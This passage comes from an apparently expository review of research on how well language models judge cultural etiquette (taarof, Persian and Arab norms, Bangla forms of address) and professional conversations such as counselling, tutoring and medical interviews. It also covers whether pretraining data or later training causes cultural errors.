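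Sadr and colleagues then tried to teach Llama 3 the custom. They kept 105 scenes for testing and used the rest to prepare 532 labelled examples. They tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of good and bad replies to make the good one more probable relative to the bad one. They also tried putting 12 examples in the prompt, with no training.

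| Llama 3 on the test scenes | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| With 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| After DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

The DPO result is impressive for so little data, and close to the native speakers' 81.8%, although they answered a different set of scenes. The model's score also rose where taarof was out of place, which suggests it didn't simply learn to refuse everything. But the evidence is weak, because the percentages work out to a rise from 17 to 19 correct replies out of 27.

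The test also closely resembled the training. The researchers kept variations of the same scene in the same set, but general rules such as "decline an invitation at first" occurred in both sets. The experiment therefore shows that Llama 3 could apply familiar rules to new scenes, but it is weaker evidence of how the model handles customs missing from the examples. GPT-4 also wrote some of the training replies and marked the test. It passed one reply that didn't fit the scene, in which the trained model insists on paying for a friend's popcorn at a cinema because the friend is "a guest in our home".

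No one seems to have published a repeat of TaarofBench on the leading models of 2026. *TARAZ* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on Persian culture, but uses short-answer questions instead of role-play.

### Judges that approve of too much

TaarofBench tests what models write, but a reward depends on what a model approves. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested approval with paired scenes about 81 Persian customs. In one pair, an elderly aunt enters the room. Her younger relatives stand up in the first version, but in the second they greet her warmly from their seats. The model has to say whether the family followed Persian tradition, and the correct answer is yes for the first version and no for the second.

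The researchers tested seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model approved of correct behaviour and of violations. Any failure to reject a violation counts as approval.

| Model | Approves correct behaviour | Approves violations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 27% | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84% | 57% | 27 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92% | 69% | 23 |
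| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 52% | 22 |
| Dorna2 8B | 91% | 70% | 21 |
| Qwen2 7B | 84% | 81% | 3 |
| Aya 8B | 57% | 62% | −5 |

The last column matters most when a model's judgements are used as rewards. Qwen2 approved of almost everything, so its approval was little evidence that a behaviour was correct. Gemma 3 was the best at recognising correct behaviour, but Llama 3.1 was much better at distinguishing correct from incorrect behaviour. A developer who tested the models only on correct behaviour would choose Gemma 3 over Llama 3.1.

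Dorna2 is a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Persian. The adaptation made it more likely to approve of both correct behaviour and violations, so it became worse at telling them apart. Sakhaeirad and colleagues suggest that Persian texts mostly mention traditions favourably, and that the model learned to approve of anything that sounded traditional. They did not test this explanation. *TARAZ* describes the earlier Dorna as trained on Persian instructions, so the change in Dorna2 might also come from post-training. The researchers wrote the scenes from their own experience of Iranian life and did not measure whether other Iranians agreed with the answers.

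The same leniency appears in an older test that covers many more countries. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,633 scenes about etiquette in 75 countries, and models had to label the action in each as acceptable, unacceptable or neutral. In one Egyptian scene, a dinner guest finishes his plate to show he enjoyed the meal. He means to be polite, but the expected answer is "unacceptable", because he should have left a little food as a sign of abundance.

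When Rao and colleagues gave the models only the country's name, the best models of the time labelled 51% to 56% of the scenes correctly. Adding a general value, such as appreciation for the host's effort, raised this to between 59% and 63%. With the exact rule in the prompt, GPT-4 reached 88%, although GPT-4 models had also helped write and filter the scenes. Two graduate students given the same rules reached 96%.

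Even when given the rule, models made mistakes that people rarely made. They were generally better at recognising acceptable behaviour than violations. They did worst when the rule had nothing to do with the action, with the better models averaging only 42%. These models are several generations old, but the result shows why telling a judge the local rule may not be enough, since the judge also has to recognise whether the rule applies.

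### Too much formality, and too much balance

Models can also make mistakes by being too polite. Bangla has three words for "you": *apni* for elders, authority figures and strangers, *tumi* for peers and younger people, and *tui* for close friends, siblings and children. *BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models choose forms of address in everyday Bangladeshi scenes. The models tended to be too formal, especially when an older person was speaking to a younger one. An aunt who calls her small nephew *apni* could sound cold or sarcastic, but a reward for formal courtesy would favour that choice.

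The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 81% of the questions on forms of address correctly, while the smallest, Llama 3 8B, answered 46% correctly. Random guessing would score 42% on the pronoun questions, because the researchers often accepted two answers.

Newer models may also be too even-handed. Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, had native speakers from five Arab countries rate replies to 1,623 sensitive questions on subjects such as family, religion and modesty. On a scale from 1 to 5, Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.84 and GPT-5 averaged 3.55. Raters who gave these models low scores complained more often about a secular or Western view, or about neutrality on matters they considered settled, than about factual errors, which they rarely mentioned.

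This is more about values than manners, and the researchers chose subjects on which they expected Arab and Western views to differ sharply. On the most contested questions, some raters gave a reply 1 while others gave it 5. But like Polite Guard's scores, general measures of good behaviour were a poor guide to local approval. All six models scored above 89 on general safety tests, and those with higher safety scores tended to have lower cultural ratings. (With only six models, that tendency could be chance.)

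A one-sentence instruction to answer from Arab cultural norms raised Gemini's rating to 4.57, a score that apparently came from the researchers' automated scorer. Gemini could evidently produce much of what the raters wanted, but did not do so by default.

### How newer models handle everyday customs

The broadest test of newer models is *CultureForest* (2026), which has 5,378 questions about customs in 53 countries and regions. Each question is based on three norms and comes in three versions. In the easy version, the model picks the one option out of four that respects all three norms. In the medium version, it judges each option separately and must get all four right. In the hard version, it writes its own answer with no options to choose from.

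| Model | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% | 51% |

Much of the drop comes from the scoring, which requires a model to judge all four options correctly. If a model judged each option correctly 85% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only 0.85⁴ = 52% of the time. Still, a judge used for rewards often has to assess a single reply, so the medium version is more relevant. The scores also varied widely by place. GPT-5.2 scored 46 points higher on its best country or region than on its worst.

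In the hard version, these three models respected about 66% to 74% of the norms and clearly violated fewer than 1%. In most of the remaining cases, their answers neither followed nor broke the norm. These results are far better than the taarof results, and newer models probably do know more, but the tasks also differ. An answer in *CultureForest* can be courteous and avoid the point, whereas the taxi passenger either offers to pay or doesn't. A small model also scored the hard version and could have missed subtle violations.

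The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models reproduce the surface markers of politeness but do not apply its norms reliably across cultures. It predicts that assistants that remember their users will adapt better, but notes that there is little evidence for this yet.

The studies are not fully independent, because three of them draw on the same source. *NormAd* and *CultureForest* take their norms from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian project that explains other cultures to the public, and TaarofBench takes several of its rules from it. The Atlas is based on interviews with community members and expert review, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it records only the dominant customs of each country. A model could score well by learning the Atlas's version of Iranian manners and still misjudge a conversation between two Iranian sisters who no longer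 practise taarof.

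## Do models judge specialised conversations reliably?

A client tells a counsellor that his drinking is nothing to worry about, because he spreads five or six beers over an evening. A friend might agree and change the subject. The counsellor should keep discussing it, since the client came to talk about his drinking, but a lecture would probably make him defend it.

Many professions call for behaviour that would seem cold between friends. A therapist may stay silent so that the client will speak, or challenge something the client firmly believes. A teacher withholds an answer that the pupil could work out. A doctor who tells a patient "The cancer has spread, and we can't cure it" lets her plan the time she has left.

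A judge that favours warmth and agreement would mark all these turns down, and models may lean that way. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, report that models express empathy with a well-liked template that includes validating feelings and paraphrasing. They suggest this is why people rate models' replies as more empathic than human ones. A reward model trained on such ratings would presumably learn to reward the template.

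LLM-GELI could make this worse because it splits a session's score among its turns. A patient who has just learnt that she is dying will probably give a low rating however well the doctor spoke, and the method could easily attribute that rating to the turn in which the doctor broke the news.

### Strangers offering comfort

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared models, experts and crowdworkers as judges of emotional support. The journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2026.

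The study used 50 English text conversations from each of four datasets. In each, one side describes a personal difficulty and a human supporter tries to help. Each dataset came with its own rating framework, a set of questions such as how far the supporter validated the other side's emotions. The four frameworks have 21 questions in total.

Three of the paper's authors served as the experts. Two are senior communications professors, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them, which may have made those two experts' judgements more alike. Most of the crowdworkers' ratings came with the datasets. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the main results use Gemini.

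The agreement figures are weighted kappas, in which a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement. The table shows the paper's results averaged over each framework's questions.

| Conversations (framework) | Experts with one another | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers chatting about a bad experience (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
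| Reddit posts on mental health, each with a reply (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Spoken accounts of a personal situation, each with a written reply (Perceived Empathy) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Live chats with a simulated partner about trouble at work (Lend an Ear) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.29 |

Across all 21 questions, median agreement was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between experts and crowdworkers. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but its detailed results support 0.33.) Gemini agreed with the experts more than the crowdworkers did on 18 of the 21 questions.

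These results count against the simple explanation that models lack the data to judge emotional talk. Gemini did not quite outdo the experts, though. The researchers compared it with the median of the three experts' ratings, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared each expert with another individual expert.

Gemini's instructions may also partly explain its lead over the crowdworkers. Its prompt contained a long guide to empathic listening, based on the researchers' reading of the field, and three examples with expert scores. According to the guide, the judge should prefer supporters who validate feelings before solving problems and who ask permission before giving advice. The crowdworkers had less help, although those who rated the Reddit replies had up to an hour of training.

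The results for single questions show where agreement was easy:

| What the question asks about | Experts with one another | Experts and Gemini | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Exploring the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Questions that encourage the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
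| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Communicating an understanding of feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. Gemini tended to agree with the experts more on questions where they agreed more with one another, with a correlation of 0.67 across the questions. For crowdworkers, the correlation was only 0.17.

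The last row, dismissed emotions, is the main exception. All three models did badly on it, with kappas between 0.05 and 0.17 across the prompts that Kumar and colleagues tried. The experts found one supporter dismissive for writing "Yea, we all wish things were different...", because it treated a particular person's trouble as something everyone goes through. A friendly tone can hide such a remark. The kappas don't show whether the models missed dismissals or saw too many of them, but either error would be serious in a reward for emotional support.

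Small differences between the other questions deserve little weight, because Gemini's figure for whether replies were relevant is 0.45 in a supplementary table but 0.23 in the main results.

### Agreeing with experts or with the person in distress

In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had described their situation also rated the reply they received. Kumar and colleagues compared these ratings with the outside judgements on six questions, such as whether the reply made the person feel understood. The crowdworkers agreed with the recipients more (median kappa 0.33) than the experts did (0.11).

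The researchers suspect that people seeking support and crowdworkers both give generous ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar even if their judgements differed. They may be right, but LLM-GELI is meant to recover what the listener felt, and the experts in this study were poor guides to that. A model could match the experts closely and still assign the wrong turn rewards. The published comparison doesn't include the models, so we don't know how well they match the recipients. *Reading between the lines* (2026) is somewhat encouraging because it reports that models match or exceed people at working out emotions from words alone.

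The recipient's feelings are also only part of the standard for judging a therapist or teacher. A client may dislike a session that helps him. Kumar and colleagues used support conversations between strangers, where warmth was usually appropriate, so their results provide little evidence of how well a model would judge a reply that is warm but professionally wrong.

### When a counsellor should not agree

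Motivational interviewing is a better test. This counselling style, in use since the 1980s, helps people change habits such as drinking or smoking by drawing out their own reasons for change. When a client defends the habit, the counsellor should acknowledge the client's view without arguing, but keep the possibility of change in the conversation.

*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) scores each reply from 0 to 3 on goal persistence, which is whether it keeps the client's goal in view, and separately on relational attunement, which is whether it respects the client's position and autonomy. The separate scores distinguish a counsellor who gives in, and so scores high only on attunement, from one who lectures and scores high only on persistence.

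The wording of the scoring instructions strongly affected how well the judges agreed. Two model judges from different companies initially reached a kappa of 0.33 on whether a reply kept the goal alive. The researchers then required each judge to quote the words that kept the goal alive, and to score the reply below 2 if it found none. Kappa rose to 0.60, though judges that agree can still be wrong.

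In the human check, agreement among three coders with two years of counselling training averaged a weighted kappa of 0.42 on attunement and 0.13 on persistence. One coder gave high persistence scores to pushy replies, although the scale is meant to distinguish persistence from pushiness. The model judge agreed better with the coders' combined verdict, with a kappa of 0.54 on attunement and 0.38 on persistence. When choosing the better of two replies, it matched the human majority in 71% of the decided cases for attunement and 76% for persistence.

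Chen and colleagues then used the scores to train three small models from the Qwen and Llama families, with confrontational replies as the bad examples. All three trained models were worse at keeping the goal in view than their untrained versions. For Qwen3-8B, the judge preferred the trained model's reply in 40% of comparisons on persistence and 61% on attunement, where 50% would mean no change.

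The example of the client with the five or six beers comes from this experiment. Before training, Qwen3 replied that this could still be binge drinking and asked how he felt about that. After training, it told him he had made a good point and agreed that how he drank mattered more than how much. A listener's rating might well go up after the second reply, much as LLM-GELI's training made replies to people in distress warmer but less fitting.

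The reward caused this, because the training data penalised only one of the two possible failures. Before training, between 24% and 60% of the models' replies were confrontational and fewer than 9% gave in to the client, so the models did not start out too agreeable. Instructing Qwen3 to handle resistance properly, without training it, raised attunement more and lowered persistence less than training did.

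### Labels that need more than the words

Counselling researchers often judge a session by labelling what the counsellor does in each turn. In *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, Cardozo, Brown and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4.1 to label 72 messages that certified facilitators of a Colombian school programme wrote to a chatbot playing a teenager in two Spanish-language practice sessions. Two Colombian psychologists with over five years' experience of the programme labelled the same messages.

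| Technique | The two psychologists | GPT-4.1 and each psychologist |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.91 | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| Affirming a strength or effort | 0.70 | 0.77 and 0.66 |
| Open question | 0.70 | 0.69 and 0.66 |
| Closed question | 0.66 | 0.47 and 0.53 |
| Simple reflection | 0.25 | 0.31 and 0.79 |
| Complex reflection | 0.55 | 0.00 and 0.00 |

A reflection restates what the client said. If a teenager says, "I only drink because everyone else does," a simple reflection might be "You drink when the others drink." A complex reflection adds what he left unsaid, such as "You're worried about being left out." GPT-4.1 found no complex reflections, although its prompt explained the difference. One psychologist found four and the other found three.

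With so few cases, the zero is weak evidence of a general failure to recognise complex reflections. GPT-4.1 still agreed with the psychologists on about 95% of messages by never using the label. A reward for complex reflections based on GPT-4.1's labels would always have been zero, so a chatbot could have learnt nothing from it.

Other results for common techniques are similar. In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), an automatic labelling system agreed with two expert annotators at kappas of 0.63 and 0.58 for the counsellor's turns, and 0.63 and 0.69 for the client's. Researchers already use model ratings on a far larger scale. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen and Wu, 2026) applied them to 1,573 therapy sessions, though with only 37 clients.

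Even when the labels are perfect, the resulting scores can favour the wrong counsellor. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, took 34 real sessions from an addiction clinic in Bengaluru, India, and had three models write replacements for the psychiatrist's turns. Human coders then scored the original and rewritten sessions with a standard manual. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 of the sessions and the psychiatrist in seven.

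The psychiatrist's turns had a median of seven words, compared with 27 for Gemini and about 45 for the other two models. The manual gives credit for reflections, and a longer turn has more room for them. A psychiatrist who says "And then?" and lets the patient talk therefore gets little credit, even though the ranking also penalised wordiness. The patients' words were the same in every version, so it is unknown whether the longer replies would have made them talk less.

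### Lessons and consultations

Research on tutoring shows that a model can fail to match human ratings even when people agree with each other. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) introduced MRBench, a benchmark of replies to mistakes in mathematics from seven language models acting as tutors. Human annotators rated the replies on eight dimensions, including whether the reply gives the answer away. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) notes that ratings from Prometheus2, an open model built for evaluation, correlated poorly with the human ratings, and often negatively.

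A reward that correlates negatively with human judgements is worse than one that doesn't correlate at all, because training would push the tutor towards what people considered worse teaching. But Prometheus2 dates from 2024 and doesn't represent current models well. The same paper describes a 2025 competition in which teams built systems to predict human ratings on four teaching dimensions. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of about 0.65, but the best systems reached F1 scores of only 0.58 to 0.72.

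Conversations between parents and children over homework mix teaching with family life. *The Homework Wars* (2025) compared GPT-4o's labels for such conversations with those of experts. Its agreement with individual experts, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 for the parents' and children's behaviour, but from 0.41 to 0.50 for the type of conflict. Labelling a conflict requires deciding what the argument is really about, which may differ from its apparent subject.

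Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring*, compared DeepSeek-V3's scoring with that of teachers at a Beijing hospital. Each of 92 medical students interviewed a simulated patient by voice, and the model and one of ten teachers scored the interview. Half the marks were for gathering information, scored on a checklist of about 40 items, and half were for communication, scored on ten broader criteria that included summarising and humane care.

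The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two raters give identical scores. It was 0.54 for gathering information and 0.29 for communication. The teachers' scores were an unreliable standard, so this gap is only weak evidence of another model handling concrete items better than tact. The teachers had no formal training in applying the criteria consistently, and differences in their strictness accounted for 52% of the otherwise unexplained variation in communication scores. Most of those scores also fell between 47 and 49 out of 50, which left little variation for the model to match.

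Gao and colleagues' figures suggest that the model was relatively harsh towards weaker students, although the researchers conclude that it was relatively lenient. The model's totals went as low as 77, while no teacher gave less than 84, and the human score exceeded the model's by a wider margin at lower scores. A school that acted on the researchers' conclusion might correct the marks in the wrong direction.

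The simulated patients had a fever, diarrhoea or a cough, so no student had to break bad news. A future test could also include the patient's rating of the student's empathy. Medical schools often hire actors to play patients, and Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring empathy in OSCEs*, compared the actors' ratings of students' empathy with ratings by the students themselves and an observer. The study also used a coding system that records each emotion a patient expresses and how the student responds. Adding a model's ratings to that design would show whether they are closest to those of the actors, the students or the observer.

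### What separates success from failure

The evidence best supports the view that models judge observable behaviour more reliably. In three settings, they did relatively well at spotting advice, questions and information, and worse at identifying complex reflections or the subject of a family quarrel. Some of this difference may come from how common each behaviour is, because a few disagreements can sharply lower kappa for a rare label. Being observable is also not enough to make a behaviour easy to judge, since Prometheus2 was poor at rating hints and other teaching moves, even though a tutor's hint appears in the text.

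A written codebook, which defines each label and gives rules for borderline cases, also helps. Counselling already has such codebooks, which *Move by Move* (2026) traces to training methods from 1968 that broke interviews into behaviours such as attending and questioning. Stronger models seem able to use such material. With one detailed codebook from earlier research, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original human coders at about 0.44, nearly the same as the 0.45 between the coders. Weaker models did not consistently reach this level. The human coders often disagreed with one another, and the best models disagreed with them about as often.

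But a codebook has to adopt a particular view of good practice. *Move by Move* describes one that sorts therapists' behaviour under eight schools of therapy, and a direct challenge that suits one school may be a mistake in another. The guide that Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini treats unrequested advice as a failure of empathy. A model that followed it faithfully would mark down an aunt for telling her nephew what to do, even if that is how she shows her love.

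The amount of similar text online might matter too, but none of these studies measured it, and the four datasets that Kumar and colleagues used allow only a rough check. Gemini did worst on Empathetic Dialogues, which has been public since 2018. It did about as well as the experts on Lend an Ear, which came out in 2025, probably too late for Gemini 2.5's training data, so training on those conversations doesn't seem to explain its success. Its training data could still have included a lot of text about how to comfort people, which is a popular subject on the web, while real therapy sessions stay confidential.

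### Untested conversations

These studies do not clearly test several of the hardest moments in professional conversations. A therapist's silence is hardly visible in a transcript, and none of the studies tests whether a model can judge if a pause came at the right time. None covers a doctor telling a family that a patient will die, a teacher handling a whole class, or a mediator working with divorcing parents. Mathematics tutoring is also a narrow sample of teaching, because a wrong sum is easier to identify than a weak argument in an essay.

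None of the studies varies domain and culture together either. They cover Colombia, India and China, but each used a different model, scoring method and kind of conversation. If GPT-4.1 agrees with Colombian psychologists more closely than DeepSeek agrees with doctors in Beijing, any of these differences could be the reason. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether their results would hold in other languages or cultures.

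Cultural and domain gaps could matter more together than either does alone. In some families, relatives expect a doctor to tell them about a fatal illness before telling the patient, or instead of doing so. Pretraining data might include both this custom and the medical guidance on honesty, yet give a model no basis for judging how a good local doctor reconciles them. Researchers could test this by using one model to score the same kind of consultation in several countries and comparing its scores with those of experienced doctors and patients in each.

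## Does the pretraining data cause these errors?

If a model interprets a respectful silence as displeasure, its pretraining data may contain too little text about respectful silences. The data may also contain plenty of such text, but the model could still make the error because the data contains far more text about awkward silences or because the prompt didn't indicate which kind of silence it was. Or the error may come from later training, for example from raters who dislike silences themselves. Adding text about respectful silences to the pretraining data would help if such text was missing, but it would not change the ratings used in later training.

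### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Absence: the pretraining data contain little or nothing about the custom | The model fails however the question is worded, and so does its base model |
| Non-use: the data cover the custom, but commoner material outweighs it or the prompt does not call it up | The model recovers when the prompt is in the local language or names the country |
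| Later training: fine-tuning examples, preference data or raters introduce the error | The base model does not make the error, and other examples or raters would change it |

A model's improvement after a cue is added to the prompt can be evidence that it already had the relevant knowledge only if the cue doesn't supply that knowledge. The word "Iran" contains no information about taarof, so a model that does better once the prompt mentions Iran probably knew something about taarof already. GPT-4's success on the NormAd etiquette test with the exact rule in the prompt doesn't show whether it knew the rule beforehand, because the prompt supplied it. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a prompt that nobody tried might have worked.

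The explanations can be true together. If a model has seen only a few descriptions of taarof, a small number of raters who like to see offers accepted might be enough to override what it learned from those descriptions.

### Counting documents in an open corpus

Gaps in pretraining data are easiest to study when the data are public. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) used the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-7B and its searchable pretraining corpus, Dolma. They gave the model openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, he probably likes to eat" and sampled hundreds of completions for each of 110 cultures. They did the same for clothing.

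They searched Dolma for documents that mentioned each dish or garment the model had named near a culture's name and said little about other cultures. If an item's link to one culture was clearly stronger than its links to the others, they classed it as memorised for that culture. By this measure, OLMo had memorised at least one food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one garment for only 45. Cultures with more documents tended to have more memorised items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing.

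These correlations are consistent with missing pretraining data causing the errors, but the method partly creates them. An item counts as memorised only if enough documents link it to the culture, so items are unlikely to qualify for a culture with few documents, whatever the model writes.

The same experiment offers better evidence that common material outweighs rare material. Generic items such as chicken or T-shirts made up 79% of the food answers and 91% of the clothing answers. Almost every generic garment appeared in Dolma at least 1,000 times as often as the memorised ones. A generic answer isn't necessarily wrong, since people in Trinidad do eat chicken. OLMo's answers also included items from better-covered cultures, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour. The more documents a culture had on the topic, the more often its items appeared in answers about other cultures. A model used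 as a judge might similarly apply Japanese manners to a Korean lunch, but Li and colleagues tested only what OLMo wrote about food and clothes.

Models can also do badly on terms that appear often in their pretraining data. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) tested models on 58,086 names and other terms associated with Arab or Western culture. In Arabic, the models struggled with some very frequent terms because the words had several senses. Many Arabic names are also ordinary words. Amal, for example, means "hope", so a corpus could contain the word many times but rarely as a woman's name. The models also had trouble with Arabic words that look the same as words in other languages written in Arabic script. The gap in performance between Arab and Western terms was smaller when the test was in English, which suggests that the models did not simply lack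 the knowledge.

Test scores can also exaggerate how much knowledge is missing. In *WikiOriginQA* (2026), models answered more accurately when the knowledge came from English Wikipedia articles or had spread into English, but the researchers caution that questions on topics with an English article may be easier. GPT-5 appeared to get 79 of 108 questions based on Japanese articles wrong, but many of those answers failed only because the marking required an exact match and the model spelt a Japanese name differently in Roman letters.

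A direct test would be to remove a culture's material from the corpus and retrain the model. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026), a study of whether models detect stereotypes, mentions a partial version of this test. DeepSeek-V2's Chinese developers filtered out training data that reflected specifically American views, and the model then did worse on tests of alignment with those views. This supports the idea that missing text matters, but a convincing test would need an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data, and the filter would have to remove text about customs as well as opinions. Safety researchers have already filtered pretraining data for other purposes, such as making models harder to misuse, so the experiment is feasible at least for small models.

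### Knowledge that the prompt does not call up

GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but correctly answered "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) uses this example to introduce a test of seven models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. The models chose between two answers, typically one American and one local. The researchers compared local-language questions that named no country with English questions that began with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

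Models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher on the English questions that included a country. The gap was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 22 points for the 27-billion version. One word from the culture, such as a local dish or currency, greatly reduced the gap even without a full sentence about the user.

This is what we would expect if the models had the cultural knowledge but didn't use it, although the test was fairly easy to pass with a cue. A model that knows the user lives in Turkey can pick the Turkish name out of two without knowing much about Turkish life. Without cultural context, GPT-4o also declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities, so some of its failures were refusals. Naming the country also made the models' short stories more alike and more stereotyped.

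Changing the language of a prompt also changes how well the model understands it. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate the two effects with roughly 80 models and 13 languages. They asked general questions that required no local knowledge, and local questions taken mostly from regional exams, each in both English and the local language. They then calculated:

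knowledge gap = (local language − English, on local questions) − (local language − English, on general questions)

The general questions measure how much worse the model handles the local language than English, and subtracting that effect should leave the benefit of asking about a culture in its own language. The scores are on a logarithmic scale that adjusts for each question's difficulty. General questions averaged −0.79, so a model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English would have about a 31% chance in the local language.

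| Languages | General questions | Local questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

For most languages, models still answered local questions better in English, but the advantage was much smaller than on general questions. The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of model-language pairs, and it did not grow with the amount of text available in the language. This may help to explain why models mostly did better on CuLEmo's emotion questions in English but better on the taarof role-plays in Persian. Using the local language can draw out more local knowledge but also cause more misunderstandings, and the result depends on which effect is larger.

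Translation may account for part of the knowledge gap. The general questions came from a test first written in English, while the local questions were first written in the local language. If translation makes questions a little harder, it would lower the local-language scores on general questions and the English scores on local ones, and the formula would count both effects as knowledge. Native speakers checked the English versions of the local questions, but even a good translation can lose a familiar term.

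Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that weak results in a local language come largely from limited proficiency rather than missing cultural knowledge. A model could have a positive knowledge gap and still get most local questions wrong in both languages. They also excluded any model that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, which removes the cases where missing knowledge would be most obvious.

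Researchers can also look for unused knowledge inside a model. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) used a simple classifier to identify which of 22 countries a cultural statement came from, based on Gemma 2 9B's internal activity while processing it. The classifier's F1 score was 0.53, against 0.045 by chance. Yet when a prompt left the country open, models overwhelmingly wrote about English-speaking cultures. So the model had information it didn't use, though recognising that a statement is about India is much easier than knowing when an Indian host expects a refusal.

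*The Culture Within* (2026) tests whether a model that contains a cultural norm also relies on it. Its 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries include one about whether a host should open a gift at once or set it aside. The researchers vary whether the prompt gives the country, a general value, the true norm or a false one. A model that applies the false norm as readily as the true one is probably just following the prompt. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) reports the failure described in its title, so a judge might work out that a conversation is Iranian and still assess it by American manners.

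### Why models keep choosing Japan

*Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) gave eight models 1,320 questions in each of 24 languages. A typical question asked the model to choose a place and say what values shape family life there. If Western data simply produced Western output, the models would presumably pick the United States or somewhere in Europe.

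The models mostly chose a country where the prompt's language is official. Among the other countries, five models named Japan most often and two named the United States, while Gemini 2.5 Flash named the two equally often. Qwen3, a Chinese model, mentioned Japan 1,861 times and the United States 483 times. In English alone, the eight models mentioned Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 answers.

The amount of pretraining text in a language seems to affect how varied the answers are. Models named more countries in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl (rank correlation 0.84). But the amount of text does not obviously explain the preference for Japan, since the web surely contains more about the United States than about Japan.

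Fernandez de Landa and colleagues therefore compared base models with their finished versions, using English prompts. They measured how evenly each model spread its answers over different places, where 1 would mean that it named them all equally often. OLMo's developers publish the intermediate versions too:

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
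| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models named more countries in total, but they named Japan and the United States far more often. Answers also became less evenly distributed in seven of eight other pairs of base and finished models. The exception was Gemma 2 9B, which hardly changed.

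This is good but not conclusive evidence that later training can create a cultural bias that was weaker or absent in the base model. Base models don't answer questions reliably, so the researchers had to give both versions a sentence to complete. A base model's answers might still vary widely just because it follows the prompt loosely. The comparison was also only in English.

The fine-tuning data do not offer a simple explanation for the preference for Japan either. Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Funnel*, used a language model to label cultural content in several training collections, including Dolci, the fine-tuning data released with OLMo 3. India was the most common location in Dolci's cultural prompts, but they labelled only the prompts, so Japan could still be common in the answers. Some of Dolci is synthetic, and the preference might have come from the models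 that wrote that part, but nobody seems to have checked.

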